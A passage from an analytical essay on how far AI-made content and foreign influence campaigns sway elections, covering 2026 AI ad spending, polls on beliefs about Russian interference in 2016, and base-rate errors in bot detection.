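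Talarico won with 60 percent of the vote as of late on election night, with counting still under way (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*). About 8 million Texans voted for governor in 2022. If the electorate was the same size, every one of the 850,000 views came from a different Texas voter, and one viewer in twenty switched from Talarico to Paxton, the video would have changed the margin by 85,000 votes, or about one point. If only 9 percent of the viewers were Texans, matching their share of the US population, the change would be about a tenth of a point.

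An effect of that size would be too small to notice in a race with a lead of around 20 points, so Talarico's win is not evidence that the video had no effect. If the video took half a point from him, he would still have won, by slightly less. If it had taken half a point from a candidate who lost by a third of a point, it would have decided the race, although it moved voters by exactly as much as in Texas. Whether a campaign decides an election depends mostly on how close the election already was. The video could also have helped Talarico, if news of a Russian attack won him sympathy.

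Much else could have influenced the Texas race. Radcliffe credits Talarico's appeal to churchgoing voters and some Republicans' unease about Paxton's scandals. Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, places the contest among the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) counts more than $112 million of advertising in the race between September 8 and September 27, 82.5 percent of it from outside groups. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, describes an online advertisement by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity that used AI to show a fake Talarico in a dress, singing about transgender children. It had millions of views by June, so a domestic group working openly probably reached more people with a fake Talarico than Russia did.

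Comparing people who voted before the video appeared with people who voted afterwards would not isolate its effect, because people choose when to vote and early voters differ from late ones. For a useful test, pollsters would have needed to record the preferences of a panel of Texans before October 20 and ask them soon afterwards whether they had come across the accusation. By the 2.8-standard-error rule, even a good panel of a few thousand would be too small to detect an effect of a tenth of a point.

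### AI-made advertisements and the Republican losses

American political campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising in 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 such advertisements, with about $20 million behind them. Its September 4 report, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), raised the count to 164 advertisements and just under $80 million. By mid-October it was 220 advertisements and at least $137 million (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put total spending at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups had produced 90 percent of the advertisements. Their share of the spending may differ. In September,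 pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 80 percent of the advertisements and 83 percent of the spending.

All these totals are too low, as the Wesleyan researchers say of their own. They find AI-made advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 percent of the videos had none. The researchers could easily miss an advertisement that used AI for its script or a background shot. Deck's figure is more than 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on AI-made advertisements that year. The 2024 total is probably that small because few of these advertisements were identified.

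Republicans then lost many races. The headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, may be right, but the losses are poor evidence for it. According to Political Wire's *Republicans Bought Tons of Ads But Did Anyone Watch?* (2026), Republicans outspent Democrats by more than $400 million in total and had the larger budget in every race that mattered. If the losses show that the AI-made advertisements failed, they also show that the ordinary ones failed, and those took most of the money. In two weeks of September and October, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races alone, about two and a half times what AI-made advertisements cost all year.

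Comparing races wouldn't settle the question either. Parties spend the most where they fear losing, so AI-made advertisements may well have been most common in the races where Republicans did badly, even if each one gained them a few votes.

The effect of these advertisements can be judged against two counterfactuals. The first is an election without them. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate for television of about six votes per $1,000, and at that rate $187 million would yield about 1.1 million votes nationwide. The second is an election in which the same sponsors spent the same money on advertisements made by people. That comparison depends on whether AI-made advertisements work better or worse than the ones they replaced.

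The closest test used brand advertising. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which Syracuse University professors and the research firm Ipsos showed ten AI-made and ten human-made advertisements to 3,000 American consumers. The AI-made ones scored about 14 percent lower on short-term effectiveness and 17 percent lower on long-term value to the brand. Only a quarter of viewers could identify an AI-made advertisement with some confidence, so the gap probably did not come from a dislike of AI itself.

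If a 14 percent disadvantage applied to votes, the Republican and other sponsors would have lost about 160,000 votes nationwide by using AI, in an electorate of about 110 million at the previous midterms. That is too few to explain a party's poor results. The 14 percent figure is uncertain because the test had only ten advertisements of each kind, so a single unusually good or bad one could shift the average. The AI versions were also made from briefs based on the brands' existing advertisements, which may have favoured the originals. AI did best with direct, product-focused messages and worst with stories. Political attack advertisements are usually direct, so their disadvantage may be smaller. AI also makes them cheaper, which leaves more money to show them.

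A campaign could measure this itself with a randomised trial comparing AI and human versions of the same advertisement. Javaid reports that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

### Verdicts on 2024

The 2024 elections were the first chance to check predictions about AI, and most observers concluded that it had mattered little. Simon and Altay argue that AI influenced results less than people thought, mainly because it is difficult to persuade people on a large scale. In the US, where most voters already had settled loyalties, campaigns spent more than $15 billion that cycle, including $1.35 billion on online advertising with Google and Meta. Any new source of political messages has to compete with that for attention. They also think that politicians' own lies did more damage than AI.

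Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, collected similar judgements from American researchers. Paul Barrett of New York University said that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". The false story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets came from politicians, and AI images of it followed. Storm-1516 mostly used actors in staged videos that year. The US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center found in September 2024 that AI had not revolutionised foreign campaigns. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms, but this counts only AI content that fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognise.

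Daniel Schiff of Purdue University agreed that AI-made falsehoods probably hadn't decided the 2024 presidential race, but he credited the precautions that platforms and states had taken. OpenAI and Meta said that their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. The audio for a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice took twenty minutes to make and cost a dollar, but the consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick on that scale. If these measures kept the effect small, 2024 is a poor guide to elections with weaker precautions. Schiff also thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, which vote counts don't measure.

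In November 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security reported no evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of the American election, but it attributed this partly to a lack of data on how such material affects voters. Nobody had run a study that could have detected an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

Simon and Altay have the better case on large effects because their argument rests on field trials that measured the effects of far larger and better-funded efforts, so it doesn't depend on anyone having looked for AI content. Their argument is weakest for contests like Romania's, with many candidates and loose party loyalties, but the published evidence there concerned payments to influencers and suspicious accounts more than generative AI. Their evidence is also becoming dated, because the chatbots of 2026 are more persuasive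 than those available to campaigns in 2024, and the trials tested no close equivalent to a persona that talks to voters for months.

The 2024 margins show how large an effect a campaign would have needed to change the result. Kamala Harris would have needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which she lost by a combined 230,000 votes or so, meaning roughly 115,000 people would have had to switch to her. At 0.75 net votes per 1,000 appearances, the most favourable limit from the trial of Facebook advertising, a campaign would have needed over 300 million appearances in those three states, or about 13 per adult. The best-known fakes of that year drew millions of views worldwide.

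## Measuring how powerful the public thinks these campaigns are

Most researchers concluded that AI had mattered little in the 2024 elections, but many voters had expected it to matter. In an Elon University survey of 1,020 American adults in April 2024, 73 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that someone would use AI to manipulate social media and influence the outcome of the presidential race. In a Pew Research Center survey of 9,720 adults late that summer, 57 percent were extremely or very concerned about people using AI to spread falsehoods about the candidates.

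Neither figure measures perceived effect. Elon's respondents predicted an attempt and Pew's expressed a worry, and a person could give either answer while believing that no votes would change. To measure perceived effect, a pollster has to ask whether the campaign changed the result or, better, how many votes it moved.

### How the question shapes the answer

Pollsters have asked about Russia and the 2016 election more often than about any other campaign. In December 2016 an NBC News/Wall Street Journal poll asked people how much Russian interference bothered them (Fortune, 2016). In August 2018 Gallup asked 1,024 adults to choose one of three statements: that Russians did not interfere, that they interfered "but their actions did not change the outcome", or that they interfered "and their actions changed the outcome" (Gallup, *Americans' Views on Russia, the 2016 Election, and U.S.-Russian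 Relations (Trends)*). In the first week of November 2018 YouGov (2018) read 1,500 adults a list of statements and asked whether each was true. In 2022 Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters how likely it was that Russian interference had changed the result.

| Answer | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bothered by Russian interference | NBC/Wall Street Journal, December 2016 | 55% | 86% | 29% |
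| Russia interfered | Gallup, August 1–12, 2018 | 75% | 90% | 67% |
| Russia interfered and changed the outcome | Gallup, August 1–12, 2018 | 39% | 78% | 9% |
| Russia spread fake news to help Trump | YouGov, November 4–6, 2018 | 59% | 87% | 27% |
| Russia "tampered with vote tallies" to elect Trump | YouGov, November 4–6, 2018 | 42% | 67% | 17% |
| Likely that Russia changed the outcome | Rasmussen Reports, 2022 | 47% | 72% | 30% |

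Even on whether Russia interfered, polls taken within a few weeks of each other found very different levels of belief among Republicans. Gallup's figure was 67 percent. Marist Poll's *Russia, Trump's Honesty & the Midterms, July 2018* (2018), based on interviews with 1,061 adults between July 19 and 22, put it at 51 percent. YouGov's *More then one-third of Republicans now believe that Russia interefered* (2018) put it at only a little over a third in early August. The most likely reason is that the polls offered different answers. Gallup's middle option let Republicans accept the intelligence agencies' finding without conceding that Trump owed his victory to Russia, and 58 percent of them chose it. Marist and Gallup both let people say that Russia interfered without deciding the election, and they found similar shares of all adults who thought the outcome changed, at 37 and 39 percent.

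Surprisingly, the 42 percent in the table who accepted that Russia had altered vote tallies, for which investigators had found no evidence, were about as large a share as had told Gallup that Russia changed the outcome by any means. YouGov gave no "not sure" option for this statement, so people who had never thought about it had to choose true or false, and 26 of the 42 points were "probably true". When YouGov offered "not sure" in the same poll, on a question about terrorists in a migrant caravan, 26 percent chose it. The share who firmly believed that Russia altered the count is therefore probably closer to the 16 percent who answered "definitely true".

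However, the format doesn't explain why the figure rose, because YouGov kept the wording the same. The Washington Examiner reported that 52 percent of Democrats believed the claim at the end of 2016. *Nearly Two-Thirds of Democrats Think Russia Changed Vote Tallies*, from the conservative outlet MRCTV, put the figure at 63 percent the following June, and it was 67 percent in November 2018. In the meantime, the FBI and the National Security Agency had said they had no evidence that the claim was true.

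Questions about concern are the easiest to misread, because respondents can say they are worried about one threat without weighing it against others. Gallup (2026) asked more than 23,000 adults about threats to that year's elections, and 40 percent were concerned at least a fair amount about someone confronting, following or recording them personally while they voted. Questions that make people choose between threats give a clearer picture. In Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 85 percent of 1,591 adults thought it likely that AI-made political content would spread misleading information about the elections. When asked to name the biggest threat to safe elections, 33 percent chose voter fraud, 26 percent misleading information and 8 percent foreign interference, down from 15 percent in January 2020.

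Some polls ask people to report on themselves. *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) describes an October survey by Scripps News and Talker Research. The 43 percent leaves out people who were fooled and never found out. Those who did find out may have had time to reverse any change of mind before voting.

### A question in the same unit as the vote effect

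Asking people whether Russia changed the outcome in 2016 measures how close they think the election was as well as how powerful they think Russia's campaign was. About 39,000 people switching sides in three states would have reversed the result, or roughly 3 in every 10,000 who voted nationally. A respondent who thinks the trolls moved only that many votes belongs to the 39 percent in Gallup's poll who said Russia changed the outcome. Someone who thinks they moved two million votes, all in states that were never close, belongs to the 36 percent who saw no change in the outcome.

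To compare belief with evidence, a pollster needs an answer in percentage points. The pollster could ask, "Donald Trump won 46.1 percent of the national vote in 2016. What percentage do you think he would have won if Russia had not run fake accounts on social media?" Subtracting the answer from 46.1 gives the perceived effect. Someone who answers 44 believes in an effect of 2.1 points, about 13 times the 0.16 points that Eady and colleagues' upper limit for Russian tweets implies across the whole electorate. For an election still to come, the pollster could describe two candidates level at 50 percent and ask what share one would win if a foreign government ran AI accounts against that candidate.

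People are bad at estimating small quantities, and many will give round numbers. The pollster should therefore report the median and the share who answer zero, and add a second question that field trials have already answered, such as how many of every 1,000 people contacted by an ordinary campaign change their vote. In Kalla and Broockman's pooled experiments, about one did. If respondents say 50 for ordinary campaigning and give an equally inflated figure for trolls, they overestimate persuasion in general and have no special fear of Russia.

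No published national poll seems to have asked for a number in this way, so polls alone can't show how much the public overestimates these campaigns' power. The clearest sign of overestimation in the polling is the belief about vote tallies, because investigators looked for what it describes and didn't find it.

### The losing side's suspicions

The share of Democrats who thought the Russian government had probably helped Trump win in 2016 was high from the start and hardly changed. In late 2016 it was 71 percent, while 71 percent of Republicans thought such help was unlikely, according to Rasmussen Reports (2018). On February 19 and 20, 2018, Rasmussen found that 74 percent of Democrats thought the meddling had probably caused Clinton to lose. Three days before that survey began, the Justice Department had announced the Internet Research Agency indictment and stressed that it did not allege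 that the outcome had changed. The figure was still 72 percent in 2022.

After losing the presidency in 2020, Republicans suspected their opponents more than a foreign government. Two weeks after the vote, 89 percent of Trump voters told YouGov that voter fraud had affected the outcome. *Which Republicans Are Most Likely to Think the Election Was Stolen?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, contrasts this with 2016, when some of the losing side thought that fake news and Russian propaganda had fooled voters. Many people on the losing side doubted the winner's legitimacy in both years, but they cited an influence campaign as the reason only in 2016.

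Trust in the count follows the same pattern, although polls about it measure belief about officials and ballots more than belief about persuasion. *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, with Trump back in office. The share of Democratic voters confident of an accurate count had fallen from 75 percent in 2022 to 55 percent, while the share of Republicans had risen from 26 to 38 percent. Republicans then lost many races in November, and Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* found that most of them suspected cheating had affected the midterms, while most voters did not. Confidence doesn't swing after every election, however. Election Updates' *Voter Confidence in the 2018 Election* found that the changes after the 2018 midterms were small enough that they could have been noise.

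Party also affects which country people suspect. Before the 2018 midterms, Democrats and independents thought Russia was the more likely culprit, while Republicans, like Trump, thought it was China, according to YouGov's *50% of Americans think Russia intefered in 2016 election* (2018). In a televised address on July 16, 2026, Trump again accused China, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party had "hacked" American elections by collecting voter records, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans are not confident in election integrity* (2026).

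The partisan gap nearly disappears when people are asked about AI in an election that hasn't happened yet. More than eight in ten people in each party told Marist in March 2026 that AI content would probably mislead voters, and majorities of both parties' voters in the AP-NORC poll called AI-made election misinformation a major problem. The 69-point gap Gallup found over whether Russia changed the 2016 result is therefore probably due more to who won than to different views of how easily people are persuaded.

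### Other people's gullibility

The third-person effect, named by the sociologist W. Phillips Davison in 1983, is the tendency to think that other people are more easily influenced than oneself. *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) examined its role in public alarm about misinformation, using two surveys of about 300 people each in the UK, both repeated in the US. Participants rated how dangerous online misinformation was and how vulnerable to it they, their family and friends, and more distant people were. The strongest and most consistent predictor of perceived danger was the gap between participants' ratings of their own vulnerability and other people's, especially that of more distant people. Dislike of new technology and sensitivity to threats predicted it only weakly and inconsistently.

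The surveys are correlational, and the link is partly logical, since anyone who thinks strangers are gullible has a reason to find lies dangerous. Comparing this explanation with the others is more informative. Altay and Acerbi also found that the participants most worried about misinformation were the most willing to like and share alarming stories about it, which gives those stories a larger audience than calmer ones.

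People can be right to believe that others are more affected than they are. The Russian tweets of 2016 reached so few people that almost everyone received fewer than the average. But it is a mistake to conclude from a higher average that most people saw more of the tweets than you did. If a survey asks about "other people" without specifying whether it means the average or most people, respondents can make this mistake unnoticed.

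People also misjudge how many of the accounts they meet are fake. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2023) describes experiments in which participants estimated the share of bots on social media before and after encountering some. At the start, participants overestimated the share and thought others more vulnerable to bots than themselves. After exposure, both biases grew, their judgement of their own ability to spot bots got worse, and their support for stricter regulation rose. The size of the overestimate depends on the benchmark. Twitter used to put fake and spam accounts at under 5 percent of its daily users, while a 2017 academic estimate put bots at 9 to 15 percent of active accounts. The growth after exposure doesn't depend on a benchmark, and it suggests that public warnings could make people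 suspect more accounts without making them better at finding the real bots.

### Reach without effect in the news

Most people learned about Russian trolls from the news. Facebook's estimate that IRA posts might have reached 126 million Americans became the best-known number about the campaign. Colin Stretch, then Facebook's general counsel, told the Senate in the same October 2017 testimony that the posts made up about one in every 23,000 pieces of content in people's feeds. Both figures describe the same posts, but the first makes it sound as if the campaign hit half the country, while the second makes it sound negligible. A reader who sees only the first will naturally take it for a measure of influence.

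In Gallup's 2018 poll, 51 percent of people who followed the Russia story very closely thought that Russia had changed the outcome, compared with 25 percent of those who followed it little or not at all. The gap doesn't prove that coverage created the belief, because Democrats followed the story somewhat more closely than Republicans, and people who already believed it had more reason to read about it. But the gap does make it unlikely that the belief came from ignorance of the news. Tucker pointed out to Hendrix that news coverage of the Twitter campaign began only after the election. That coverage could therefore influence only opinion about what had happened, not the vote.

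### Campaigners who exaggerate to their paymasters

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow company behind Doppelganger, a campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. In September 2024, a group of European news organisations published stories based on a large leak of the company's internal files. According to the files, the SDA's accounts posted nearly 34 million comments in the first four months of that year.

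*The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argues from the files that the SDA misled its customers in the Russian government about how well its work was going. SDA staff collected Western articles, fact-checks and official warnings about Doppelganger and presented them as proof of success. Rid concluded that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. A newspaper that quoted the SDA's own figures would therefore help the company by alarming readers and by giving it another article to show its customers.

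The leaked performance report's count of 34 million comments could be accurate, since software can post that many, but it measures only output. A claim that the comments shifted opinion is a sales pitch, made without a control group. The files are good evidence of the SDA's targets, methods and intentions, but poor evidence of its effect. Rid's reading also has a limit, since a company can exaggerate and still have some influence. The files can show that the SDA's claims were unsupported, but not that it had no influence.

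### Perception hacking

Some operators exaggerate their influence to people in the country they target. Facebook's security staff popularised the term "perception hacking" in 2020 for attempts to make people believe that a campaign is large and powerful when it is not. Their standard example is what the IRA did just before the American midterms of November 6, 2018. A website in the IRA's name had a countdown clock and a message that the agency controlled how Americans' votes were cast and counted, so voting was pointless. The site listed about a hundred Instagram accounts as proof. Facebook had blocked most of them the day before, after a tip from law enforcement, and it then blocked the rest.

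A hundred Instagram accounts could hardly have moved a measurable number of votes, but the operators only needed journalists and voters to repeat their boast. A YouGov poll conducted on the same days found that 42 percent of American adults thought Russia had definitely or probably tampered with the vote tallies in 2016. The boast can't have caused that belief, because most of the interviews would have taken place before many people had heard of it, but that belief shows why such a claim might seem credible.

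The success of perception hacking has to be measured by what people believe. A researcher could randomly assign people to read a news story that repeats a campaign's boast about its influence, a story that also reports how few accounts the campaign used, or an unrelated story. Asking everyone how many percentage points they think the campaign shifted the vote would show how much the boast raises the perceived effect and how much the extra facts lower it.

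### When worry is reasonable

The strongest reply to this is that most polls don't ask about past votes, so worried respondents may be making a sound judgement about something else. Those who told Marist that AI content would probably spread misleading information in 2026 were right, as the Talarico video showed. People can also worry about the next election while doubting that influence campaigns affected the last one. Chatbots are far more persuasive than anything the IRA had, and a tiny effect could change the result of a race decided by a few hundred votes. Someone who sees a 2 percent chance that an influence campaign will decide an election can reasonably be very worried, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

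Others may have different harms in mind. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, that he worries less about voters falling for fakes than about people dismissing real evidence as fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said that a fake showing a politician behaving badly can make viewers think less of the politician even when they know it's fake. That effect would be hard to test in vote studies. Sarah Kreps of Cornell described how tiring constant vigilance becomes. A voter worried about any of these harms could answer "very concerned" and still estimate that no votes were moved.

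That defence applies to worry, predictions and broad judgements about harm, but not to claims about what happened in 2016. Fear of future chatbots is no reason to think that Russia altered the vote count that year, and concern about weary, suspicious voters can't explain why Democrats were more than eight times as likely as Republicans to say that Russia had changed the result.

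## Measuring the harm done by fear of interference

Someone who believes that Russia altered the vote count in 2016 may trust the next count less, whatever Russia actually did. Like an effect on votes, this harm has to be measured against a counterfactual, in this case how much people would trust elections if they had a realistic idea of what influence campaigns achieve. People who already distrust elections also have more reason to believe in interference, so distrust and belief in interference would be correlated even if the belief did not reduce trust.

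### Thinking that other voters are fooled

*The presumed influence of election misinformation on others* (Nisbet, Mortenson and Li, 2021) surveyed 2,474 American adults in March 2020, during the Democratic primaries. Respondents rated five statements about how much false or misleading news stories influenced them, and the same five about other voters. They also said how democratic they thought American politics was, and how satisfied they were with the electoral process and with democracy in general.

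People who thought misinformation had more influence on others were less satisfied. After adjustment for factors including how much people thought it influenced them, each standard deviation of presumed influence on others went with satisfaction 0.22 standard deviations lower. The link was about as strong among Republicans as among Democrats and independents. The researchers' explanation is that people accept defeat when they think the process was fair, and an election decided by deceived voters doesn't look fair. But presumed influence accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

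The survey covered all misinformation, but the researchers randomly varied the source named in the questions. According to Nisbet and colleagues' *OLS regression results appendix* (2021), respondents thought misinformation influenced other voters slightly less when the question named foreign sources than when it named none. Naming liberal or conservative sources had a similar effect. Satisfaction with democracy did not differ significantly between the wordings, but this is weak evidence that presumed influence is harmless. The wording changed presumed influence so little that any resulting change in satisfaction would have been perhaps 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting that takes more than 6,000 people per wording, and the survey had about 485.

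Nisbet and colleagues concede that a single survey can't establish which belief came first, although their title uses the causal word "reduces." A voter who is already unhappy with politics may blame the gullibility of others.

### Changing what people read

Two later studies, which Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett published together in 2026, come closer to a causal answer. Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* summarises both. In one, about 670 people answered eight surveys between September 2020 and January 2021, and the researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own average. This removes the effect of fixed traits such as lifelong cynicism. When people came to see misinformation as more widespread or more persuasive, their satisfaction with democracy fell. But the fall in satisfaction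 could have come before the change in perception. Believing that misinformation persuades people was most strongly linked to lower satisfaction among liberals, and was not linked to it among conservatives, which fits the polls in which Trump voters blamed the 2020 result on fraud more than on persuasion.

In the other study, researchers showed 2,177 people either one of four infographics about election misinformation or nothing, shortly before the 2022 midterms. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) describes a similar experiment with 1,790 Americans. One group read an alarmist article about disinformation, another read an article that added evidence of disinformation's limited reach, and a third read nothing.

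| Experiment | What people saw | Change in satisfaction with democracy, in points, compared with seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Alarmist article | −0.19 |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | Balanced article | 0.00 |
| Mortenson and colleagues | Misinformation is widespread and persuasive | −0.26 |
| Mortenson and colleagues | Misinformation is widespread but not persuasive | −0.26 |
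| Mortenson and colleagues | Misinformation is rare but persuasive | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Mortenson and colleagues | Misinformation is rare and not persuasive | −0.38 |

These effects are small. The average would fall by 0.19 points if about one reader in five answered one point lower on the scale.

The experiments gave conflicting results about reassurance. The balanced article did no damage, but the most reassuring infographic did the most damage. People rated that infographic as less credible than the others, so some may have reacted against a claim they didn't believe. The screening of participants may also have contributed. Only people who saw an infographic had to pass a comprehension check, and judging by the published figures, about 410 people remained in each of those groups, compared with about 540 in the group that saw nothing. Those who remained may have differed from the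 group that saw nothing in more than what they had read. Both experiments would have been stronger with a placebo, such as an article on an unrelated political problem, because reading anything gloomy about politics might lower satisfaction.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results also raise doubt about whether fear lowered satisfaction. The alarmist article raised the perceived threat of disinformation by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, and the balanced article lowered it by 0.81. If fear lowers satisfaction, the balanced article should have raised satisfaction noticeably, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that people respond more strongly to alarm than to reassurance. The alarmist article's effect on satisfaction could also be due to chance, since it only just reached significance (p = 0.041).

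Neither article changed whether people thought it important to accept election results. But the question was about a principle, and voters can support that principle yet abandon it when their own side loses. The alarmist article raised support for restricting online speech by 0.19 points. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024) found in two experiments that such coverage had no measurable effect on political trust, but lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news.

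Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, showed 916 social media users news reports about the Internet Research Agency. Some reports conveyed certainty that the agency had affected Americans' behaviour, and others conveyed doubt. The difference in wording did not significantly change belief that the agency had influenced the public in general, but it did change how far people thought it had influenced Republicans and Democrats. Those beliefs were associated with differences in confidence in the 2016 and 2020 results. This association is again only a correlation, because the researchers randomised only the reports.

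The dismay that one article causes may fade as quickly as most of the persuasion measured in surveys. But news about interference reaches far more people than the campaigns do, and it continues for years. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to build up with repetition, but their experiment used a single article.

### When a foreign government takes sides

Supporters of different parties can react differently, which an average across all voters doesn't show. In March and April 2018, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 2,948 American adults to imagine the 2024 presidential election, randomly varying how involved China, Turkey or Pakistan was, if at all. According to a passage from their article on Election Law Blog, 5 percent disapproved of the country's behaviour when it stayed out, and disapproval was 35 points higher when it only endorsed a candidate.

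Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, found that Americans were more likely to condemn foreign interference in an election, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign country sided with the other party than when it helped their own. Respondents rejected military retaliation even when their own party was the target. Tomz and Weeks conclude that interference can divide and weaken a country without provoking the demand for retaliation that a military attack would.

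Because the scenario varied at random, the study shows that news of intervention causes these reactions, at least in people reading about an imaginary election. Real voters hear the news from politicians who dispute it, and can choose not to believe it. The study still gives a reason to report the loss of trust separately for each party when measuring harm. A foreign power could also create some division by letting people discover its preference, without persuading anyone to vote differently.

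### How a good detector accuses real people

Fear of interference also harms real people who are mistaken for fakes. Attribution paranoia, the readiness to see a hidden campaign behind ordinary speech, leads to such mistakes. Even a good test can flag more real people than fakes if fakes are rare.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 (1 percent) are fake. A detector catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the real accounts. It flags 95 fake accounts and 495 real ones, so only about one in six flagged accounts is fake, even though the detector classifies 95 percent of all accounts correctly.

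The share of flagged accounts that are fake depends on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all the accounts tested. If an investigator uses the same detector only on accounts that posted identical text within minutes of one another, perhaps 30 percent will be fake. Of 1,000 such accounts, the detector will flag 285 fakes and 35 real ones, so about nine in ten flagged accounts will be fake. Investigators therefore have good reason to look for evidence of coordination before testing individual accounts.

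When fakes are rare, reducing false flags helps much more than catching more fakes. In the first example, if the detector caught all 100 fakes but still wrongly flagged as many real accounts, only about one flag in six would be correct. If it caught 95 fakes and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of real accounts, it would flag about ten real people, and about nine flags in ten would be correct.

False flags also make a campaign look bigger than it is. In the example, the detector flags 5.9 percent of accounts, almost six times the true share. An analyst who needs only the total can correct it without accusing anyone:

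true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected estimate here is (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 1 percent of accounts. If the false-flag rate were really 4 percent instead of 5, the same 590 flags would imply that 2.1 percent of accounts were fake, more than twice as many. A published estimate of the number of bots is therefore reliable only if there is good evidence for its false-flag rate.

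### The Hamilton 68 list

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags and stories were being promoted by about 600 Twitter accounts, which the alliance described as linked to Russian influence efforts. Clint Watts, who had testified to the Senate that spring, helped create it. The alliance kept the list of accounts secret, saying they would otherwise change their behaviour. Journalists often reported the results as the activity of "Russian bots".

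Twitter's staff used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts were on the list. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails about what they found. Only 36 of the 644 accounts had registered in Russia. Yoel Roth, who worked on Twitter's safety policy, concluded that the list contained many genuine right-leaning users and that the dashboard was wrongly presenting conservative conversation as Russian. In January 2018, two senior Democrats in Congress had cited the dashboard when they asked Twitter and Facebook to investigate Russian support for #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag popular among Trump's supporters.

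The alliance replied that it had never claimed Russia controlled every account. Its list included people who repeated Russian themes, knowingly or not, and it blamed the press for ignoring this. Its defence has some merit, because the country where an account was registered is a poor test of who runs it. The Internet Research Agency tried to make its accounts look American, so Russia could have run more than 36 of the accounts on the list.

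But the main problem is that, even on this defence, the list mixes trolls with sincere people who agree with them, so it can't show what the trolls are doing. If most of the accounts belong to American conservatives, the dashboard will show whatever American conservatives are discussing that day. The error was hard to correct because the list was secret, so people on it could not object and outsiders could not estimate the share of accounts wrongly included. The alliance's replacement, launched in 2019, follows officials and state media that are openly tied to foreign governments.

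### Calling opponents bots

Ordinary users also misjudge which accounts are bots, and they have much less evidence to go on. *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (Wischnewski et al., 2021) found that people were more likely to judge a Twitter profile to be a bot when it expressed political views opposed to their own. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots* (Yan et al., 2021) found that Republicans tended to mistake conservative bots for people, while Democrats tended to mistake conservative people for bots.

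Suppose, with made-up figures, that a user spots 60 percent of fake accounts and wrongly suspects 20 percent of real ones. If 1 percent of accounts are fake, only one in 34 accounts the user suspects is fake. The other 33 belong to fellow citizens whose opinions the user discounts. Since the user mostly makes this mistake with opponents, the user will also underestimate how many people disagree.

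Better information from the platform helps, but it can also lead to new errors. In November 2025, X began to show the country where each account was based. Users quickly found that some popular accounts that presented themselves as American Trump supporters were run from Africa, South Asia or Eastern Europe. But a foreign location doesn't prove a foreign campaign. X pays popular accounts a share of its revenue, so a person in a poorer country can earn money by posting about American politics without any government's involvement.

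Some labels were also wrong, because virtual private networks and recent travel can make an account appear to be in the wrong country. Israel's foreign ministry used a label that placed the journalist Motasem Dalloul in Poland to suggest that his reports from Gaza were false, and he responded with a video of himself among the ruins there. Others circulated screenshots showing the US Department of Homeland Security's account as based in Israel, but X said the screenshots were fake. If X's labels were right 98 percent of the time and 1 percent of the accounts that claimed to be American were foreign, about two-thirds of those labelled foreign would still be American.

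### What general warnings do

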